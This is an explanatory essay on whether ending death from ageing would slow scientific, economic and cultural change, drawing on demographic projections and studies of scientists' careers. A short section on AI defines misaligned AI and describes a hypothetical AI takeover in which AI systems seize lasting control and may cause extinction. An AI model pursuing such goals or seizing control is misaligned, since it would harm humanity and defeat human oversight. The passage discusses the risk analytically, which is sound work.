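# Would ending death from ageing slow human progress, and how does that risk compare with advanced AI?

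## The question and its terms

From early adulthood, a person's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years because the body deteriorates. Death from ageing is death that results from this increase in risk, which some biologists hope to slow or stop. More years of healthy life look like an obvious gain for the individual, and the doubts are mostly about the effects on society. When old people die and young people take their place, the mix of scientific ideas, moral views and people in power changes, even if nobody has changed their mind. This process is called generational replacement, and some people fear that a society would become rigid without it. Many people who think about the long-run future also fear advanced AI, which raises the question of how the two dangers compare.

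### What ending ageing would and would not do

A hazard rate is the probability per year that something, such as a life or a ruler's time in office, will end, given that it has lasted until now. If a person's hazard rate stays fixed at *h*, they live another 1/*h* years on average, and their chance of surviving another *t* years is e^(−*ht*).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), assumes that future medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. El.kz's *AI could extend human lifespan to 1,400 years* puts that risk at about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of a little over 1,400 years (1/0.0007). At that rate, about 7% of people would die within the next century and half within about 990 years, while 3% would still be alive after 5,000. People would still die from accidents, violence and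 some diseases.

The answer depends heavily on the death rate assumed. Fight Aging!'s *An Illustration of the Cost of Aging on Individual Health and Survival* (2017) puts the gain at about 600 further years for an American man whose risk of death stays at its age-20 level. Alex Comfort, a British gerontologist, estimated in 1964 that if people kept the vigour of 12-year-olds, half of them would die within about 700 years. Cryonics Archive's *Misadventure as a Cause of Death in a Long-Lived Population* objects that the American death rate for ages 10 to 14 in 1981, 29.6 per 100,000, does not yield his figure (it yields roughly 2,300 years). João Pedro de Magalhães, who studies the biology of ageing, told Scientific American that people without cellular ageing could live for a millennium and potentially for 20,000 years. An average of 20,000 years requires an annual death rate of 0.005%, far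 below that of young adults today, so that figure depends on a much safer world as well as on younger bodies.

The thousand-year figures also assume rejuvenation. Someone who only stopped ageing at 70 would still have a yearly risk of death of about 2%, and could expect to live about 50 more years.

People in this debate tend to confuse three prospects. The first is modest life extension, in which treatments add years or perhaps decades but the risk of death still rises with age. Barnett (2020), in *Effects of anti-aging research on the long-term future*, sketches such a scenario (he calls it completely made up), where a treatment in the mid-2030s adds five to ten years of life. Each generation would still give way to the next, but later.

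In the middle case ageing stops altogether and the hazard rate stays flat. This is the case that the argument about stagnation mainly concerns.

The extreme case is true immortality, which probably requires digital minds, which are people who exist as software that emulates a brain, with backup copies elsewhere. Such a person would survive an accident or assassination that destroyed one copy. This matters especially for arguments about tyrants, because a tyrant with well-hidden backups might survive a coup that could kill one who merely does not age.

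*Against immortality?*, an essay on a forum of the effective altruism movement, shows that views on extending life can depend heavily on the length of the extension. Its author would gladly raise life expectancy by 10% or 50% but would be much more hesitant to multiply lifespans by 100 or 10,000. Ending ageing at today's accident rates falls between those two cases, since 1,400 years is less than twenty times a present-day lifespan. The essay addresses this middle case with a thought experiment about the past. Its author imagines a button that would have stopped people who lived 100 to 3,000 years ago from ageing or dying of disease, and does not want to press it.

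One reader replied that nobody will face such a button, because treatments will probably arrive in small steps, each adding a year or so of life, and society can watch the effects of one step before taking the next. This medical forecast seems right, and gradual change makes a sudden social shock less likely, but it is less reassuring about effects that take a century to appear.

### Dynamism, stagnation and lock-in

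Dynamism is the rate at which a society produces and adopts new ideas, techniques, firms, values and leaders. Four parts of it matter here: science (theories and methods), values (moral and political views), power (who governs and who runs institutions) and the economy (firms, techniques and owners of wealth). Dynamism can rise in some of these while falling in others. Barnett, for example, expects the end of ageing to speed up economic growth and intellectual progress, since skilled people could work for many decades without mental decline. He also expects values to drift more slowly and inequality to grow, and he asks readers to picture the top 50 technology companies with much the same people in charge as 30 years earlier.

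Stagnation is a long period in which technological, economic or moral change is very slow or absent. A milder slowdown does not count. Few people would call a civilisation stagnant if its economic growth fell from 2% to 1.5% a year, because its output would still double every 47 years, compared with every 35 before.

Lock-in is an event after which some feature of the long-run future, such as the values of those in power, becomes far less uncertain and very hard to change. It differs from stagnation because a stagnant society may recover when circumstances change, while a locked-in society has lost the ability to revise something important, though it may go on inventing things quickly. For example, a regime could fix its ideology permanently and still fund excellent engineers. Whether slow replacement could lead to lock-in is therefore a separate question from whether it would slow progress.

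An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-run potential, either through extinction or by leaving humanity in a permanent and much worse condition. Ordinary stagnation does not meet this definition, but stagnation that ended by locking humanity into a very bad state would.

### Where the worry comes from

The best-known statement comes from the physicist Max Planck (1949), in *Scientific Autobiography and Other Papers*, which appeared in German a year earlier. He wrote that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up", not because it convinces them. This claim is now called Planck's principle, and is often shortened to the quip that science advances one funeral at a time. Planck made the remark in an autobiography, gave no data to support it, and was writing only about science.

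Others have extended it to society as a whole. Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, called death life's single best invention because it clears away the old to make room for the new. *Increased Longevity and Cultural Stagnation* treats this line as the core of a fairly common objection to longer lives. *Against immortality?* adds a political concern that many repressive dictators die of natural causes, and had one of them lived on, he might eventually have conquered the world and kept control of it.

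Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, has made the claim repeatedly. Merion West's *Elon Musk’s Bad Take on Longevity* (2023) quotes an interview with the German outlet WELT in which he opposed very long lives because "most people don’t change their mind; they just die". He said society would then be stuck with old ideas, and complained that many countries already have extremely old leaders. IBTimes UK's *Musk Declares Human Death Could Be Beaten With 'Extremely Solvable' Longevity Breakthrough* dates almost identical remarks to 2022. It also reports that he said on a podcast on 6 January 2026 that longevity was "an extremely solvable problem", and presents this as a dramatic reversal.

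On 22 January 2026 (date confirmed by Rogelberg 2026), Musk spoke at the annual meeting in Davos with Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he again called ageing very solvable and thought it highly likely that people would extend life and perhaps even reverse ageing. But he also said "There is some benefit to death", and warned of "some risk of an ossification of society", in which arrangements would become fixed and life would lose its vibrancy. He had probably not reversed his position, since a forecast that ageing can be solved is compatible with a judgement that solving it could harm society.

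Musk added at Davos that there is a reason why people do not live longer. This sounds like a claim that lifespans are short because death benefits society, which would be contentious as evolutionary theory. The worry about ossification does not depend on that claim, because death could have useful social effects even if human lifespans evolved for other reasons.

### The argument, step by step

Musk and Planck offer remarks, and a remark is hard to test. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

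1. Without death from ageing, new people take the place of old ones far more slowly.
2. Ideas, values and power change largely through such replacement.
3. Nothing else makes up for the loss.
4. The resulting slowdown is large enough, and lasts long enough, to damage the long-run future.

The first premise is close to arithmetic, though the size of the effect depends on birth rates as well as death rates. Serious disagreement starts with the second. *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible* cites gay marriage, civil rights and environmentalism as areas where culture changed within people's lifetimes. These examples show that people can be persuaded, but not what share of the total change comes from persuasion, which is what the premise is about. It could easily be true in one domain and false in another. A high death rate also doesn't guarantee change. For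 most of history people died young, yet their techniques and customs often stayed much the same for centuries.

The most important unknown for the third premise is why older people are less flexible, to the extent that they are. If the cause is biological decay, a treatment for ageing might restore flexibility as well as prevent deaths. If the cause is having learned a great deal and settled on firm expectations, a 300-year-old with a young brain could be more set in their ways than anyone now alive. Will Bradshaw, who had worked in ageing research, raised this in a reply to Barnett. He expected that much of the loss of flexibility comes from ageing but did not think anyone knew how much. He also pointed out that a 25-year-old may learn less well than a 15-year-old because of normal development, which no therapy for ageing would undo. Institutions might also compensate, and Bradshaw suggested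 term limits for a wider range of official and academic posts. Those limits would first have to be adopted, and the people who would need to vote for them may be the ones who hold the posts.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which gets the least attention. Here Bradshaw treats technology and culture differently. For technology, he relies on the Technological Completion Conjecture, which says roughly that a civilisation that keeps developing technology will eventually acquire every important capability open to it. If so, a moderate delay matters little in the very long run, and it might even help by leaving more time to deal with dangerous inventions. He knew of no equivalent conjecture for culture, where a large shock could conceivably do lasting damage. A person could therefore accept the first three premises and be unconcerned about slower science, but still worry a good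 deal about values and power.

The argument works only if all four premises hold in the same domain. Evidence that scientific progress depends on older scientists dying, combined with evidence that dictators would rule longer, does not show that either slower science or longer dictatorships would be an existential threat.

### The comparison with AI

Misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. "Hostile AI" means a misaligned system that acts against people in pursuing those goals, which it may do without hating them, simply because they are in the way. The outcome that worries researchers most is AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future. Takeover might cause human extinction, or it might leave people alive with no say in their future. It could therefore be an existential catastrophe under either part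 of the definition. Stagnation from long lives could be one only under the part that does not require extinction, since ending ageing would not itself make people extinct.

The second part of the question is whether ending death from ageing would do less damage than misaligned AI, about as much, or more. The answer depends on how likely each harm is, how much of the future it would spoil, and whether anyone could later reverse it. Musk raised both worries in the same half-hour at Davos, where he urged people to be very careful with AI and mentioned the *Terminator* films, but he did not rank them.

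How one ranks the two risks also depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so the billions of people now on course to die of ageing count very heavily. On an impersonal view, the total value of the future matters, including the lives of people who may never exist, so a small chance of permanent damage to that future can outweigh many deaths today.

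The two risks are worth discussing together for a practical reason: the stagnation argument concerns effects over centuries and depends on people staying in charge throughout. As a rule of thumb, Bradshaw proposed asking how likely it is that humans will still be making the important decisions in 50 to 150 years. If advanced AI arrives soon, whether it turns out well or badly, the effects of slow generational replacement may never have time to build up.

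Advanced AI may also be what ends ageing. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise decline and die, and finds it plausible that people now alive would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. Anyone who accepts some danger from AI in exchange for longer lives needs to know whether those longer lives would themselves harm society.

In an essay, the blogger Nostalgebraist draws a less practical link between the two subjects. Nostalgebraist traces the fear of AI to the wish to defeat death, and sees in both a refusal to hand the future over to whoever comes next. *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible* replies that children are human and AIs are not, so a parent who makes way for a child has not agreed to make way for a machine. That is a good reply about AI, but it leaves open how much room children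 would have if their parents never died.

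## How slowly a population that does not age would be renewed

A population of constant size in which everyone dies at 80 gives a baseline for how much ending ageing would slow the replacement of old people by new ones. Each year one-eightieth of the population, or 1.25%, dies and is replaced by births, and 30/80, or 37.5%, is under 30. Rich countries, where few people die young, are fairly close to this.

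If ageing stopped and everybody had the same 0.1% chance of dying each year, slightly higher than the 0.07% risk of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be 1,000 years. If the population stayed the same size, births would replace only 0.1% of it each year, so turnover would be 12.5 times slower. With a constant number of births, the share of the population older than *a* equals the chance of surviving to that age, e^(−*ma*), where *m* is the hazard rate. The share younger than *a* is 1 − e^(−*ma*), so about 3% of people would be under 30. Half would be over 690.

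Growth changes this a lot. If the population grows by a fraction *g* each year, the generation born *a* years ago started out smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−*ga*). The share of people under age *a* is then 1 − e^(−(*m*+*g*)*a*), and yearly births equal a fraction *m* + *g* of the population.

| Population | Births per year | Share under 30 | Size after 500 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
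| Everyone dies at 80, no growth | 1.25% | 37.5% | unchanged |
| No ageing, no growth | 0.1% | 3% | unchanged |
| No ageing, 0.5% growth a year | 0.6% | 16% | 12 times larger |
| No ageing, 1% growth a year | 1.1% | 28% | 148 times larger |

A non-ageing population that grew by 1% a year would have nearly as large a share of young people as one whose members die at 80, but about 11% of its members would be over 200. Growth adds newcomers without removing anyone who is already there, which matters more for power than for ideas.

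The last column shows why growth can't be a permanent solution. At 1% a year, 8 billion people become about 180 trillion in 1,000 years, which leaves less than one square metre of land for each. Moving into space helps only for a while. If settlers spread outwards at a constant speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, so its yearly growth rate after *t* years is 3/*t*, which is 1% after 300 years and 0.1% after 3,000. Eventually a population that doesn't age has to grow very slowly, and then it has few young people.

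The share of young people would fall slowly if births held steady. If ageing stopped today in a population where everyone used to die at 80, and the yearly number of births stayed the same, under-30s would still make up a little under a fifth of the population after 90 years and about 7% after 500. If each generation were instead only three-quarters the size of the one before, roughly what 1.5 children per woman implies, their share would fall to about a tenth within 90 years.

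If births stay constant, the number of young people never falls, but their share shrinks as older people accumulate, until the population levels off at 12.5 times its original size. A society that capped its population at today's size would instead have to cut births by 92%. In both cases, 3% of people end up under 30. If progress depends on the number of newcomers, only the society that cuts births has a problem, but both do if it depends on newcomers being able to outvote or displace their elders.

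### How many children people would have

For a non-ageing population to grow by 1% a year, women would need to have about 2.8 children each at an average age of 30, or about six at an average age of 100. Fertility in most places is far below either figure. Geruso and Spears (2023) note that two-thirds of people now live in countries where fertility is too low to stop the population from shrinking generation after generation.

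It's unclear whether longer lives would raise or lower birth rates. Thinking Complete's *Is death bad?* argues that birth rates would fall sharply, because somebody who lives five times as long probably won't want five times as many children, and because governments would impose limits if people did. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* points out that the longest-lived societies, such as Korea, Italy and Japan, already have birth rates low enough to shrink their populations. This is weak evidence about ending ageing, since wealth, education and contraception could explain both the long lives and the small families. Women there also still lose their fertility in middle age. If a treatment removed that limit, people who now run out of time could have the children they wanted, and some might raise a second family a century after the first.

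The biodemographer S. Jay Olshansky's estimate of population growth under immortality assumes a constant birth rate. More's *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer* quotes him as telling the US President's Council on Bioethics that if Americans stopped dying altogether, the population would grow more slowly than in the post-war baby boom. He took a birth rate of 15 per thousand people, or more realistically 10, and gave doubling times of 53 and 80 years. (The standard formula gives 46 and 69.) But if people finish having children by 45, the birth rate per thousand keeps falling as the share of people over 45 grows. Holding it at 10 or 15 for centuries requires larger families or much older parents.

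### Projections for Sweden and the world

Gavrilov and Gavrilova made the best-known projection of a population without ageing in *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (2010), to find out whether defeating ageing would cause overpopulation. They used Sweden because its data are unusually detailed and accurate (*An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*, 2018). In their main scenario, the risk of death stops rising at 60, and Sweden's population grows from 9.1 million in 2005 to 11.0 million a century later, an increase of about 22%.

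In the other scenarios More describes, Sweden's population falls by about a third by 2105 with no intervention, and by 28% if 10% of Swedes stop ageing. If that share starts at 10% and grows by one percentage point a year until only 5% refuse, the population falls by 13.5%. It grows most, by 47%, if rejuvenation starts at 40 and reduces the risk of death to that of a ten-year-old.

The growth is so modest because fertility is low. If each generation is *r* times the size of the one before, and *r* is below 1, a population in which nobody dies approaches a limit of 1/(1 − *r*) times its starting size. With one child per couple, *r* is one half and the population only doubles.

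Gavrilov and Gavrilova present this as good news, and it does ease the worry about crowding. But the population stays small only because there are few births, which adds to the worry about stagnation. The main scenario leaves fertility unchanged, so Sweden in 2105 would have roughly the same number of young people whether or not ageing ended. If ageing ended, they would live among 11 million people instead of about 6 million, so their share of the population would be little more than half of what it would otherwise be.

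Lower death rates can cause this kind of shift without an end to ageing. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* compares two ways of slowing population decline up to 2050: giving a country Japan's death rates, or raising its fertility to replacement level immediately. In at least 28 countries and territories, Japan's death rates would leave a larger population. Bulgaria, for example, had 6.9 million people in 2021, and the UN forecasts 5.5 million in 2050. It would have 5.9 million with replacement fertility and 6.3 million with Japanese death rates, but fewer of the 6.3 million would be young.

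In *Opportunities and challenges of a world with negligible senescence*, Hughes, Kuhn and colleagues (2015) forecast world population using International Futures, a long-range model that links population to the economy, energy and food. They assumed that over 20 years, starting as early as 2020, new treatments would nearly eliminate death and illness from disease and end infertility. The population in 2100 would then be 14.8 billion, against 10.1 billion in the base case, according to extracts in Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence*. It could be as low as 11.6 billion if crowding leads people to have fewer children, or as high as 20 billion if longer fertile lives lead to more births. If the extra 4.7 billion people in the central case were all people who would otherwise have died, the share of young people would be about a third lower than in the base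 case.

Davis (2023), in *Life Extension and Overpopulation*, reaches a more worrying conclusion about crowding. By his formula, which includes deaths from causes other than ageing, a life expectancy of 120 would add little to the population at rich-country fertility, but a life expectancy of 1,000 can bring severe overpopulation even at very low fertility. This probably doesn't contradict the Swedish result, because Gavrilov and Gavrilova projected only 100 years ahead, and in their main scenario people keep the death risk of a 60-year-old, which gives men a median lifespan of 134. A limit of 1/(1 − *r*) can also be uncomfortably high, since the population could still quadruple if each generation were three-quarters the size of the one before.

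To prevent overpopulation, Davis prefers to limit reproduction among people who use life extension. If governments managed to enforce this, the low birth rate would prevent overpopulation but make renewal about as slow as it can be. The usual answer to the worry about overpopulation therefore makes stagnation a greater worry, and someone defending the end of ageing can't fully answer both with the same fertility assumption.

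### What fewer newcomers would do to firms and growth

New firms are one of the main ways an economy adopts new techniques, and their share of all US firms has been falling for decades. Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin (2024), in *Demographic Origins of the Start-up Deficit*, attribute roughly half of this fall to slower growth in the supply of workers since the late 1970s. In their model, established firms grow and fail at much the same rates whether or not the workforce is expanding, so additional workers mostly end up in new firms. When the workforce grows more slowly, the economy needs fewer new firms. Consistent with this, the survival and growth of established firms have changed little, and the same pattern appears when they compare US states. Their earlier estimates were higher, at about two-thirds initially and about 60% in a March 2021 revision.

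The finding concerns how fast the number of workers grows, and it does not depend on older people being worse at starting firms. In the example where births stay constant, a population without ageing grows by more than 1% in the first year, because hardly anyone dies, and by about 0.5% a year after nine decades. If healthy people kept working, the workforce would grow too. By this mechanism, ending ageing could therefore raise the start-up rate for some decades, before the rate fell as growth slowed.

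Many economists attribute growth in living standards to people discovering new ideas, and their models usually assume a constant or growing population. Jones (2022) raises a larger concern in *The End of Economic Growth?*, showing that if fertility stays below replacement, standard models of this kind predict that living standards level off while the population gradually vanishes. He also finds that even a society that adopts the best policy can get trapped in this outcome if it delays doing so.

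In a simple version of such a model, the growth rate of the stock of ideas is proportional to *N*/*A*^β, where *N* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of ideas, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *N* is a fixed share of a population that shrinks by a fraction η each year, then *A* never rises above (1 + β*g*₀/η)^(1/β) times its present level, where *g*₀ is today's growth rate of ideas.

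If *g*₀ = 2% and β = 3, values chosen only for illustration, and the population shrinks by 1% a year, the stock of ideas ends up at 1.9 times today's level. A population without ageing would lose only 0.1% a year even if births stopped completely, and its stock of ideas would eventually reach 3.9 times today's level. The difference takes centuries to appear, since after 100 years the two figures are about 1.7 and 1.9.

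In this model, ending ageing partly protects a society with low fertility from the outcome Jones describes. The model assumes that a 300-year-old researcher finds as many new ideas as a 30-year-old, which conflicts with Planck's principle. With the same numbers and a constant population, growth in ideas would still drop from 2% to about 0.3% a year within a century. That slowdown comes from the end of population growth, which mortal people on a finite planet would face as well.

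### Older but not frail

A population that does not age would not have the widespread poor health or the low number of workers per retired person found in today's oldest countries, which people often have in mind when they expect a world without ageing to be sluggish. Longer lives are also not the only cause of an old age structure. In *Passage to Methuselah*, Vaupel and Gowan (1986) projected the US population over a century under three assumptions: no further progress against mortality, a 2% yearly reduction, and a breakthrough in 2000 that halved death rates. The population shifted substantially towards older ages under all three, including the one with no further progress.

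How old a population is also depends on what counts as old. *Faster Increases in Human Life Expectancy Could Lead to Slower Population Aging* compares three projections for Europe, ranging from no increase in life expectancy to a rise of about 1.4 years per decade, according to Medical Xpress (2015). The study raises the threshold for old age as life expectancy rises, instead of fixing it at 65. It finds that by this measure, faster gains in life expectancy can mean slower population ageing. The measure suits questions about disability and dependence better than questions about experience and entrenchment, where the years a person has already lived may matter more than the years they have left.

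Ending ageing could almost double the share of the population able to work. If people die at 80 and work from 25 to 65, half the population is of working age. In a stationary population that does not age and has a 0.1% hazard rate, more than 97% is over 25 and fit to work. More cites a 2008 McKinsey Global Institute estimate that even raising the median US retirement age by two years over a decade would add almost $13 trillion to GDP over 30 years. Retirement and healthcare in their present form, which Barnett puts at 22% or more of American GDP, would also end.

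The projection by Hughes and colleagues supports part of this, with GDP per head in 2100 about 30% above the base case. But people still retire in their model, at an average age of 114 by 2100, and paying for it means raising public pensions from 6% of GDP to about 14% and savings from 22% to 29%. Healthy people might not retire, in which case these figures are too pessimistic. The treatments would be unaffordable on a wide scale even in the richest countries at a starting price of $10,000 per healthy year gained, and poor and middle-income countries would struggle to afford them at $5,000.

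Coey (2026) also expects that if AI makes radical life extension possible but expensive, people will spend a large and growing share of their income on it, because a rich person values an extra year of life more than another car. That spending would be rational, but it would leave less money for research and new firms.

In science, the opposing argument is that long lives would relieve the shortage of researchers that Jones's model predicts. A physicist who trains until 30 and retires at 65 spends nearly half of the years before retirement preparing. If the annual risk of death were 0.1%, the same training would be followed by centuries of work on average. A society with few births could then still have many fully trained scientists, though nearly all of them would have learned their field a very long time ago.

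## Whether science depends on the death of older scientists

Scientists who learned their field centuries ago would hold it back only if long experience makes people reject new ideas, or if their presence keeps people with better ideas out of the field. Planck's principle is mainly about scientists rejecting new ideas, but the best evidence concerns established scientists keeping others out.

### Early tests of Planck's principle

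Taken literally, Planck's principle is that opponents of a new theory never change their minds, which a single convert is enough to refute. Researchers have therefore tested a weaker version, that older scientists accept a new theory more slowly than younger ones. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in 1978 with Darwin's theory of evolution, and others followed in the 1990s. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) conclude that these tests gave little support even to the weaker version.

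Albert Einstein's career suggests that a theory can gain acceptance while a leading older scientist still opposes it. Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) recount in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* that he transformed physics at 26 and spent his later years attacking quantum mechanics with a series of paradoxes. Physicists adopted quantum mechanics during his lifetime anyway. They later observed some of the effects he had offered as paradoxes, which strengthened the theory.

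Azoulay and colleagues argue that revolutions of this kind are rare and that scientists who ignore them lose a great deal. They expected established figures to matter more in ordinary research, where no single result is decisive and scientists compete over which questions and methods deserve attention, so they looked for the effect there.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Azoulay and colleagues identified 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession, by their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these "stars", 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or winning grants. Their median age at death was 61, and 85% died before 70. On average, each had published 138 papers and received $16.6 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

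To find out what happened to the stars' fields, the researchers first had to define them. They took every paper from a star's last five years on which the star was the last-named author, which in the life sciences marks the head of the laboratory. For each paper, they used an algorithm from PubMed, a database of medical research, to find the papers closest in subject. The algorithm compares titles, abstracts and keywords, and does not use citations or collaborations. Each set of papers counts as a subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, had 12 such papers and therefore 12 subfields. One of them, on how yeast forms spores, contains 72 related papers, some older than his own and some newer. The subfields are narrow, and half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star have no papers in common.

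The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields between them. Azoulay and colleagues compared these with 31,142 control subfields, which they built in the same way around papers by stars who were still alive. Each control paper had appeared in the same journal and year as a dead star's paper, with a similar number of authors and citations, and its star was within five years of the dead star's age. The researchers then estimated

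ln E[*y*] = subfield effect + year effect + subfield-age effect + β₁·After + β₂·(After × Treated)

where *y* is the number of papers in a subfield in a given year, After equals 1 once the star has died (for controls, once the matched star has died), and Treated equals 1 for the dead stars' subfields. The death changes output by a fraction e^(β₂) − 1, over and above whatever happened in the control subfields.

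They split the papers by whether any author had ever published with the star. The star's own papers do not count.

| Papers in the star's subfields | Change after the death |
| --- | --- |
| By former collaborators | −21% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, in the least-cited quarter of papers | −3% (could be zero) |
| By everyone else, between the 75th and 95th percentiles for citations | +13% |
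| By everyone else, between the 95th and 99th percentiles | +26% |
| By everyone else, in the most-cited 1% | +38% |

Grants followed the same pattern, falling by about 23% for collaborators and rising by about 12% for everyone else. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, total output in the subfield rose by around 5%, which the researchers could not clearly distinguish from zero. The changes began only after the death and grew over the following years. Papers by non-collaborators increased whether the star died suddenly or after a long illness, so succession planning by dying stars probably does not explain the increase.

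Most of the additional papers came from people who had previously done little or no work in the subfield. These newcomers took on its mainstream questions using ideas from elsewhere, and growth was concentrated in papers that cited nothing from the subfield. This fits the first half of Planck's statement better than the second, since the newcomers were mostly established scientists from neighbouring areas rather than a new generation. A world without ageing would still have plenty of such outsiders.

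The stars probably hadn't kept outsiders away through formal power, because in the five years before their deaths only three of the 452 sat on NIH panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. Reputation seems to have mattered more. Where the star's funding had been above the median, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 18% after the star's death, against 1% where it had been below. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders don't want to challenge a leading figure. The stars' friends may also have kept outsiders away after the death. Growth was weaker in tight-knit subfields and in those where former collaborators sat on grant panels or wrote many editorials, though most of these differences are too imprecise to be sure of.

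### How much the funerals are worth

These results are a poor guide to how much ending death would slow science. Azoulay and colleagues compare a field that has lost its dominant figure with one that still has its own, and a star who simply left research would presumably leave much the same gap. The ages at death also suggest that ageing was not the main obstacle. Stars who died relatively young account for most of the effect, and among those who died older it is small and imprecise. If mental rigidity in old age had held these fields back, the deaths of the oldest stars should have led to the most new work.

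There are other ways to explain that pattern. Some of the older stars may already have been losing influence, so their deaths changed less. The boost was also largest in subfields where the star's group had been losing momentum, which is what Planck would have predicted. In an earlier version of their paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". That is a much weaker claim than Planck's, but without ageing, stars could keep their position several centuries too long.

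Whether science as a whole gains from these deaths is unclear. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so at least some of their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Science also loses everything the star would have gone on to write. On the published averages, non-collaborators wrote about 3.3 papers a year in a typical subfield, and a star worked in roughly seven subfields, so an 8.6% increase comes to roughly two extra papers a year. The stars had published about four papers a year over their careers. Papers vary widely in value, and a star's last papers may be worth less than the newcomers' best ones, but this evidence does not suggest that science gains much when a leading researcher dies at 61. Azoulay and colleagues think the stars' net contribution to society was probably positive.

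A crude extrapolation from the same estimates suggests that if every subfield permanently had a living star who deterred outsiders as much as these did, outsiders would write about 8% fewer papers in any given subfield and about 27% fewer of the most-cited 1% (1 − 1/1.38). That would be a loss of new directions, but well short of stagnation. The estimate could be too low, because deterred outsiders can currently go to fields without a dominant figure, and after centuries without deaths there might be few of those left. It could also be too high, because in a field with twenty living stars, perhaps none would dominate. The evidence all comes from the life sciences, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that succession may work differently in mathematics, where people often work alone, or in particle physics, where everyone needs the same machine.

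### How scientists' work changes over a career

Studies of whole careers cover many more people but are worse at separating cause from effect. Cui and colleagues, in a 2022 preprint, followed about 1.1 million scholars who had published for at least twenty years. Over a forty-year career, the average age of the papers a scientist cites rises from eight years to twelve, and the share of references at least ten years old rises from 25% to 40%. This drift, about one month per year of career, appears in every field they examined and is fastest in mathematics, where old proofs stay useful.

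One month per year is a slow drift, since a scientist who stopped reading altogether would cite papers that grew older by twelve months every year. These scientists therefore keep up with about eleven-twelfths of their field's movement. Nobody can know whether the drift would continue at the same rate for 300 years, but if it did, a scientist's average reference would be 33 years old. That scientist would be out of date but would still have read a good deal of work from the last few decades.

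A larger study by the same group, *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation*, appeared in *Science* in May 2026. Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans studied 12.5 million scientists who had each published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020. Steimer (2026) explains in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that they distinguish novel papers, which connect areas of work that nobody had connected before, from disruptive papers, which replace older ideas. As their careers go on, scientists produce more novel but less disruptive work. Wu told Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, that "Aging people are not less creative, they are just creative differently". According to the site, the paper that a scientist cites most often over a lifetime typically came out two years before their own first publication.

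If that is right, a scientific community of 300-year-olds would be good at combining ideas and poor at discarding them. How worrying this is depends on whether the team's measure of disruption matches what people ordinarily mean by a breakthrough.

The measure looks at later papers and sorts them into three groups. Some cite the paper in question but none of its references (*n*ᵢ), some cite both (*n*ⱼ), and some cite only the references (*n*ₖ). The disruption index is then

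*D* = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ)

*D* is meant to approach 1 when a paper overturns earlier work, because later papers then no longer need to cite that work. About a quarter of scientists who work for forty years or more produce a paper in the top 10% on this index early in their careers, and the chance falls sharply with career age in every field.

The sociologists Larrègue and Gingras (2026) argue in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that the index measures only referencing habits. A paper cited only three times can score 0.33 if two of the citing papers cite none of its references. When they labelled all the countries in the *Science* team's data, Iraq and Nigeria came out as the most disruptive, with positive scores for over 55% of their papers. China, which the team presents as an example of youthful disruption, came 66th with 27%, although scientists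 in all three countries have almost the same average career age. High scores are more common in small research systems, where authors may cite local work instead of the international literature.

This is a serious problem for the comparison between countries. It matters less when comparing the early and late work of the same scientists, who mostly stay in one research system, but even there a change in how scientists cite is not necessarily a change in how original they are. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) also calls for researchers to reconsider whether the index measures paradigm-shifting creativity. Azoulay and colleagues applied a version of the index to newcomers who entered the fields of star scientists who had died. The newcomers' work did not radically disrupt those fields, even though much of it was very highly cited, which suggests that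 a field can improve without scoring well for disruption.

Older scientists compare more favourably when judged by output and citations. Gingras, Larivière and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns*, studied more than 13,600 university professors in Quebec, of whom 6,388 had published between 2000 and 2007. Productivity rose steeply until age 40 and more slowly until 50, after which those still publishing held steady at about three papers a year. The average impact of a paper fell until the early fifties, then rose until 70. Among professors still publishing, the yearly number of papers in the most-cited 10% kept rising until 70.

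These professors showed signs of losing touch with the newest research, but only after 40. Until then their references became more recent with age, which conflicts with Cui and colleagues' finding that the drift starts at the beginning of a career. The Quebec data cover professors of different ages at one time rather than following them through life, so differences between generations may explain some of this. People who still publish at 68 are also unusual, since their less successful colleagues have often retired or stopped publishing. Across all professors, including the inactive ones, the number of highly cited papers levelled off after 40 but did not collapse. This is roughly what one would expect if older scientists remain useful while gradually losing touch with the newest work.

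The decline also varies widely between scientists. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) analysed 49 million publications by 3 million scientists and measured how quickly each scientist moves into new fields. They modelled the number of fields a scientist has worked in, *F*, as *F* ∝ *N*^β, where *N* is the number of papers the scientist has written. For Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, β was 0.72, so each doubling of his papers increased his number of fields by about 65%. For a specialist physicist in their sample, β was 0.23, so the same doubling increased the number of fields by only about 17%.

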